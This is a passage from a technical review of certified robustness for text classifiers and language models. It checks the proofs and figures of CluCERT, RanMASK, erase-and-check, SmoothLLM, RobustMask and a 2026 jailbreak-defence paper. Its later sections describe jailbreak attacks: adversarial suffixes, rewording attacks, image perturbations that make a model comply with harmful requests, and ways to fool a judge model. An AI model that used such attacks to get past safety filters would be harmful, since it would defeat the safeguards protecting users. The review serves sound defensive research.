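Their second theorem states that clustering increases the certified radius. It assumes that clustering raises the correct class's share of the votes by some amount and lowers every other class's share by the same amount. They conclude that the lead grows, so the old condition holds for a larger budget. Even under that assumption, the radius may not grow, because it is a whole number. In the 40-word example with $\gamma$ equal to 1, raising the top-class probability from 0.95 to 0.96 leaves the radius at five words.

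More seriously, the assumption concerns only the original text. The deployed classifier will also cluster the samples of an altered text, and a different group may then be the largest. Suppose the model labels one group of 550 samples "positive" and the other 450 "negative". The vote across all 1,000 samples is 55%, which is too low to certify the text against even one changed word. Clustering counts only the larger group, so the vote becomes unanimous and the formula gives a radius of six words.

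Now the attacker changes one word, which appears in 10% of the samples. If the affected samples are spread evenly, 55 of them are in the positive group. If these move to the negative group, it becomes the larger one, by 505 to 495. The classifier then discards all the positive samples and returns a unanimous "negative", so changing one word has flipped a prediction with a claimed radius of six.

Clustering also undermines the statistical bound on the vote. The Clopper–Pearson method requires independent samples with the same fixed probability of a vote for the winner, but after clustering, whether a sample counts depends on all the other samples.

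A filter applied to each sample separately would avoid both problems. The classifier could treat "discard" as an extra label and still count discarded samples in the total. The standard proof would then apply, but discarding a sample would no longer raise the top label's share.

### Letting a language model choose the words

Before hiding any words, *CluCERT* prompts a language model to rank the words in the text by importance, combines the answers to several prompts, and keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked words. Wang and colleagues compute the certified radius on this shortened text. They argue that this ties the guarantee to the text's core meaning and avoids using samples on unimportant words.

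The resulting certificate covers an attacker who changes the shortened text. But in practice an attacker would normally change the full text, and the language model would then select the words again. Suppose the model shortens "the film was good but far too long" to "film good long". If the attacker replaces "far" with "tediously", the model might select "good tediously long" instead. Changing one word in the full text would then have changed two of the three positions in the shortened text. A change that affects the model's ranking more strongly could change all three.

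A certificate for the full text would need a limit on how much the selection can differ after $r$ changes, and *CluCERT* doesn't provide one. Wang and colleagues applied the same shortening step to RanMASK and Self-Denoise when they compared radii, so RanMASK's figure of 2.78 also applies only to shortened texts.

Zeng and colleagues faced a similar choice. For attack tests on SST-2, they tried choosing which words to hide based on the probability a language model assigns to each, since an attacker's replacement is often an unlikely word. With 30% of the words hidden, this raised accuracy under TextFooler from 12.9% to 23.4%. But changing one word can alter the probabilities of its neighbours, and therefore which other words are hidden. The masking formula would not apply, because it assumes that every choice of positions is equally likely. They used this variant only in the attack tests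 and computed their certificates with uniform masking.

### What the CluCERT experiments support

The table gives the main *CluCERT* results on AG-News. Lower attack success is better:

| Method | Mean reported radius | Attack success, TextBugger | Attack success, DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 2.78 | 47.1% | 42.6% |
| Self-Denoise | 3.08 | 34.4% | 30.9% |
| CluCERT | 3.51 | 29.8% | 26.9% |

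The attack results don't depend on the proof, and they are useful evidence that the system resists these two attacks better than the alternatives do. They also suggest that most of the improvement over RanMASK comes from filling the gaps, since Self-Denoise achieves much of it. Shortening the text helps a little. Without it, the attack success rates against CluCERT are 32.7% and 28.5%.

The radii show that votes become more decisive when the samples read like ordinary text. Clustering adds little, since the mean radius without it is already 3.38. But these figures are not guarantees for the deployed system, because the proof doesn't cover the synonym lookup, the clustering or the shortening. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 would correct the formula, but the proof still wouldn't cover those steps.

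The attack tests couldn't have exposed an invalid certificate either, because Wang and colleagues certified ChatGPT-3.5 but attacked Vicuna, a smaller open model. An attack that stayed within the radius and changed a certified prediction on the same model would have shown directly that the certificate was invalid.

### Questions that decide the matter

1. Is the radius possible at the stated noise level? A masking method cannot certify one changed word unless it hides more than half of the text. The reported medians of 1 for RanMASK at 40% and MaskPure at 10% fail this test.
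2. Does the search return the last budget that passed? RanMASK's printed algorithm returns the first one that failed.
3. Does every factor in the bound hold for the attacker's best choice? RanMASK's $\beta$ and CluCERT's $\gamma$, as computed, describe an average choice.
4. With more than two classes, does the bound limit how much a rival can gain from all the others? CluCERT's approximation limits only what the winner can lose.
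5. Does each processing step see only the visible words of one sample? MaskPure's gap filling passes. CluCERT's synonym lookup sees the hidden words, and its clustering compares samples with one another.
6. Does the radius count changes to the text that the attacker submits? CluCERT counts changes to a shortened version. In the dispute over *Text-CRS*, the question was likewise whether limits on moved words and vectors cover an actual insertion or deletion.
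7. Do the certificate and the attack results come from the same model at the same settings? MaskPure's attack results come from a masking rate at which no certificate is possible, and CluCERT's come from a different language model.

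## Certified scores for language models that generate, refuse or rank

The certificates described so far protect a label, such as a news topic or "spam". Voting over random samples fails for chatbots because they return free text, and few replies match word for word. Two refusals in different words would count as votes for different classes. Most prompts also have no single correct reply to score against.

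Researchers therefore add a step that turns each reply into a label. For arithmetic problems, which CluCERT's tests include, the label can be the final number. For a search engine, it can be whether a document is among the top $K$ results. For a robot, Seferis and colleagues suggest using the chosen action. For open-ended replies, they use a second model to check whether two replies mean the same thing. For safety, the usual labels are "harmful" and "harmless", and a second model, the *judge*, assigns them.

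### What the judge decides

Seferis and colleagues certify a model that reads an image and a text prompt. The attacker alters the image to make the model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. They keep the text fixed, add Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, and have the judge label each reply. The model and the judge together form an ordinary two-class base classifier, so Cohen and colleagues' formula gives the radius.

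The guarantee is that no image within the radius can change the label the judge gives to most of the replies. It doesn't cover changes to the text or make every reply harmless. With a 90% vote, the judge still considers one reply in ten harmful, and near the edge of the radius almost half could be. A system that returns a reply instead of a label has to check that reply too.

The judge can also be wrong. Let $q$ be the lower bound on the share of replies it calls harmless, and suppose it mislabels harmful and harmless replies at the same rate $\varepsilon$. The true share of harmless replies is then at least

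$$p = \frac{q - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

With $q = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $p$ is 0.875. Whenever $q$ is above one half, $p$ is at least as large as $q$. Seferis and colleagues conclude that $q$ is safe to use without correction even if the error rate is unknown, provided that rate is below 50%.

That conclusion does not hold if the judge is lenient. Suppose the judge never mislabels a harmless reply but labels 20% of harmful ones harmless. If 45% of the replies are harmless, the judge labels 56% of them harmless, and the system can get a certificate for "harmless" although most of its replies are harmful. An attacker might also look for images that produce replies the judge mislabels. The certificate therefore covers only the judge's verdict, and separate tests are needed to measure how often that verdict is right.

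The experiments used LLaVA 1.6, an open model, with Gemma 2 as the judge. The theory predicts that $n$ samples give a fraction of about $1 - 1.64z/\sqrt{n}$ of the radius that unlimited samples would give, where $z$ is 3.29 at the error level of 0.1% used here:

| Samples | Predicted share of the full radius | Time per certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46% | 2.8 seconds |
| 1,000 | 83% | 38 seconds |
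| 10,000 | 95% | Not reported |

The measurements were close to the formula's predictions. With 100 samples, the average radius was about 60% of the radius at 1,000 samples and about half of the radius at 10,000. Certified accuracy fell less, by about 10% and 15% in the same comparisons. According to the formula, using 1,000 samples instead of the customary 100,000 reduces the radius by about a sixth, which may be acceptable, but using 100 reduces it by more than half.

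### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, presented the first defence with a certificate against adversarial prompts and reported its certified accuracy on harmful prompts. Their method, *erase-and-check*, labels the prompt instead of the reply, using a classifier, called a safety filter, that flags harmful prompts. The attacker adds tokens to a harmful prompt so that the filter fails to flag it.

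In the simplest version, the attacker can only add tokens at the end. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the prompt as received and with its last 1, 2, …, $d$ tokens erased. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

If the attacker added at most $d$ tokens, one of the erased versions is the original prompt. So if the filter flags the original, erase-and-check must reject the altered prompt, whatever the added tokens are. Certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. The filter's accuracy was 92% on 520 prompts with the language model Llama 2, and 100% on 120 prompts with DistilBERT, a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task. With only 120 prompts, a score of 100% is consistent with a true rate as low as about 97.5%.

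This score stays the same however large $d$ is, unlike every certified accuracy curve earlier in this report. A filter that flags everything would have 100% certified accuracy at every budget but would be useless, so false alarms matter too. They increase with the budget, because the filter checks more shortened versions of each harmless prompt and may wrongly flag any of them. For example, "Explain how to break into a career in law" becomes "Explain how to break into" when the end is missing.

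A certified accuracy on harmful prompts therefore needs the acceptance rate for harmless prompts beside it, at the same $d$:

| Where the attacker can add tokens | Filter | Most tokens erased | Harmless prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | Llama 2 | 20 | 97% |
| At the end | DistilBERT | 20 | 98% |
| In one block anywhere | DistilBERT | 30 | 98.3% |
| Scattered anywhere | DistilBERT | 6 | 99.2% |

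The 98.3% figure represents 118 of 120 prompts, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%. The test was also fairly easy. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, which include requests to describe the life of Marie Curie or the traditions of Halloween. Harmless questions about poisons or computer security would probably cause more false alarms.

The guarantee is one-sided because it doesn't stop an attacker from making a harmless prompt look harmful. Kumar and colleagues argue that users have no reason to do this to their own prompts. That seems right for a chatbot with one user, but less so if a third party can insert text into the model's input.

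Erase-and-check can certify the large budget because it gives up the guarantee for harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same erased versions could certify at most $d/2$ added tokens instead of $d$, or 10 instead of 20. *RS-Del* lowers the share of votes that a class needs to win, and erase-and-check takes this idea to the extreme by requiring only one vote for "harmful".

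The certificate covers only additions to the prompt. If the attacker rewords the request, the original prompt is no longer among the erased versions, so the proof does not apply.

A faster variant checks a random 30% of the erased versions. It detected more than 90% of harmful prompts with up to 20 adversarial tokens at the end, while the DistilBERT filter without erasing detected none of the prompts with 20. This is attacked accuracy rather than certified accuracy, because the variant may skip the erased version that the proof relies on.

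### SmoothLLM and fragile attacks

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence that makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and has a judge label the model's replies. It then returns one of the replies that agree with the majority label. The paper also includes a result it calls a certificate, but this differs from the certificates described so far.

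The result assumes that the attacker has added a suffix that is *$k$-unstable*. This means that the attack works if fewer than $k$ characters of the suffix change and fails if $k$ or more do. Let $\theta$ be the probability that a random copy changes at least $k$ of them. With $N$ copies, the defence returns a harmless reply with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\theta^t(1-\theta)^{N-t}$$

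In the experiments with Llama 2, the average attacked prompt had 168 characters, of which the suffix made up 95. The table applies the formula to such a prompt, with ten copies and 16 changed characters in each:

| $k$ | One copy stops the attack | The vote stops the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 8 | 78% | 99% |
| 10 | 39% | 34% |
| 12 | 9% | 0.1% |

The result is therefore only as reliable as the value of $k$, which describes a known attack, and nobody knows how large $k$ could be for a new one. A standard certificate assumes nothing about the attack except its budget. Adding copies also makes the defence worse once $\theta$ is well below one half.

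Robey and colleagues call the assumption a simplification and support it with tests. Suffixes from GCG, an automated attack, usually stopped working after small random changes. SmoothLLM with more than six copies could reduce GCG's success rate on the Vicuna model from 98% to below 1%, and an attack adapted to the defence did no better. But SmoothLLM only about halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack that rewords the request and has no fragile suffix, on Vicuna and GPT-4.

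The character changes also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. With more noise, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. Several common judges classify that reply as harmful, which makes the defence look worse than it is.

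### A theorem that doesn't match its proof

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) returns to the standard kind of guarantee. The defence shows the model random subsets of the user's tokens, always keeps the system's instructions, and takes a vote between refusing and complying. Llama-3-8B is fine-tuned to cope with the missing tokens.

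This is random masking, so the standard masking bound applies. Let $\rho$ be the share of samples that show none of the changed tokens. The winner's lead over the runner-up must exceed $2(1-\rho)$. The theorem and algorithm in the February 2026 paper instead require a lead above $1-2\rho$, which is lower by 1. The paper's proof derives $2(1-\rho)$ but then treats it as the theorem's inequality. A later proposition uses the correct form.

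A simple case shows that the printed condition is wrong. Suppose each sample shows 70% of the tokens and the model refuses unless the sample contains a particular trigger token. On the original prompt the vote to refuse is unanimous, so the lead is 1, well above the 0.4 that the printed condition requires for one changed token. But if an attacker changes one token to the trigger, 70% of the samples show it and the vote changes to compliance. Cheng and colleagues describe the same kind of classifier to argue that no tighter bound is possible.

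Since a lead can't exceed 1, the correct condition needs $\rho$ to be above one half. That limits the radius as follows:

| Tokens shown | Largest possible radius | Published median radius | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 28 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 3 | 24 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 1 | 21 | 56.1% |
| 40% | 1 | 18 | 62.4% |
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 0 | 8 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 0 | 1 | 68.3% |

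MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Every published median in the table is above the maximum, so none is a valid guarantee. Cheng and colleagues recommend showing 70% of the tokens and report 73.5% certified accuracy against five changed tokens at that setting, but the correct figure is zero. A certificate against five tokens is possible only in the first row, where the model has lost half of its MMLU accuracy.

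Other figures in the paper also look wrong. Certified accuracy at the recommended setting is 89.4% under one attack and 90.1% under another, although a certificate for a given prompt doesn't depend on the attack. The paper gives SmoothLLM an average certified radius of about 4 tokens, although SmoothLLM's result defines no radius. The attack tests, in which GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, don't depend on the theorem.

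### Keeping documents out of the top results

In a different kind of attack, someone edits a low-ranked page to push it into a search engine's top results. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts a query as certified if no document ranked below $K$ can enter the top $K$ through a limited number of word substitutions.

This definition doesn't measure whether the top documents are relevant. Like the certified ratio in WordDP, it would give a high score to a system that always puts the same useless pages first, so ordinary ranking quality must be reported with it. The RobustMask system scored 34.1 with 60% of the words masked and 34.3 without masking on MRR@10, which measures how near the top the first relevant result appears.

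The system scores a document by averaging its relevance, from 0 to 1, over masked copies. If an attacker changes $R$ words, only the share $D(R)$ of copies that show a changed word can get a different score, and each of those scores can rise by at most 1. The document in place $K$ therefore stays ahead of an edited competitor if its lead is greater than $D(R)$. The threshold is $D(R)$ rather than $2D(R)$ because the attacker changes only one of the two documents' scores.

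Liu and colleagues multiply $D(R)$ by two further factors. One is the probability of drawing one particular set of visible words, which doesn't belong in the bound because $D(R)$ already adds up the probabilities of all the affected sets. For a 58-word passage with six words visible, this factor is about 1 in 40 million, which makes the bound so small that almost any lead would be enough.

The other factor is the average relevance of the edited document's copies, which they estimate by sampling from the unedited document. If the unedited document scores 0.2, the estimate will be near 0.2, even though the attacker is trying to raise the score. RanMASK's $\beta$ has a similar flaw.

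The paper reports that 58% of queries are certified for the top ten, against 9.5% for CertDR, an earlier method limited to listed synonyms. It also claims to certify over 20% of top-ten documents against changes to 30% of the content, but this is very unlikely to be a valid guarantee. In a passage of 58 words, the average length in the paper's data, 30% is 17 words. With 90% of the words masked, 89% of the masked copies would show at least one changed word, so the tenth document would need a lead of more than 0.89 over the eleventh. Neighbouring results rarely differ that much. The paper also describes a majority vote on which of the two documents is more relevant, but this could certify against changes to at most six words.

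As with the token-subset defence, the attack results are more useful. Stuffing a page with the query's words pushed it into the top ten in 92.9% of attempts against an undefended ranker, and in 11.9% when 90% of the words were masked.

### Attack length and query cost

Attacks on chatbots are long compared with these budgets. Kumar and colleagues consider suffixes of 20 tokens, while the harmful prompts in their data average about 16, so the attacker writes more than half of what the model reads. A majority vote with masking can't give a guarantee then, because even if each sample showed only one of the 36 tokens, 56% of the samples would show a token the attacker wrote.

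Random deletion handles the change in length but has a similar problem. Certifying 20 insertions requires a deletion rate above 96.6%. At that rate, 57% of the samples of a 16-token prompt are empty, enough to decide every vote.

Erase-and-check does cover 20 tokens, provided they form one block. If they can be scattered, a 36-token prompt has about 55 billion erased versions. The number of model runs varies just as widely between the other methods:

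| Method | Changes covered by a valid guarantee | Model runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check, tokens at the end | 20 added tokens | 21 |
| Erase-and-check, scattered tokens | 6 added tokens | About 6,500 for a 14-token prompt |
| SmoothLLM | None without the assumption about $k$ | Usually up to 20 |
| Image smoothing, Seferis and colleagues | Changes to the image only | 100 to 10,000 |
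| Token subsets, Cheng and colleagues | At most 6 substituted tokens | 100,000 |

The smoothing methods that return a reply also need a judge to label every sample. For rankings, Liu and colleagues use 50 to 200 masked copies per document, so reordering 1,000 search results takes at least 50,000 model runs per query.

For erase-and-check, the table shows the number of runs needed to handle each prompt in daily use. Measuring its certified accuracy takes far fewer. With a deterministic filter such as DistilBERT, it takes one run per harmful test prompt, because the score is the filter's accuracy on the unaltered prompts.
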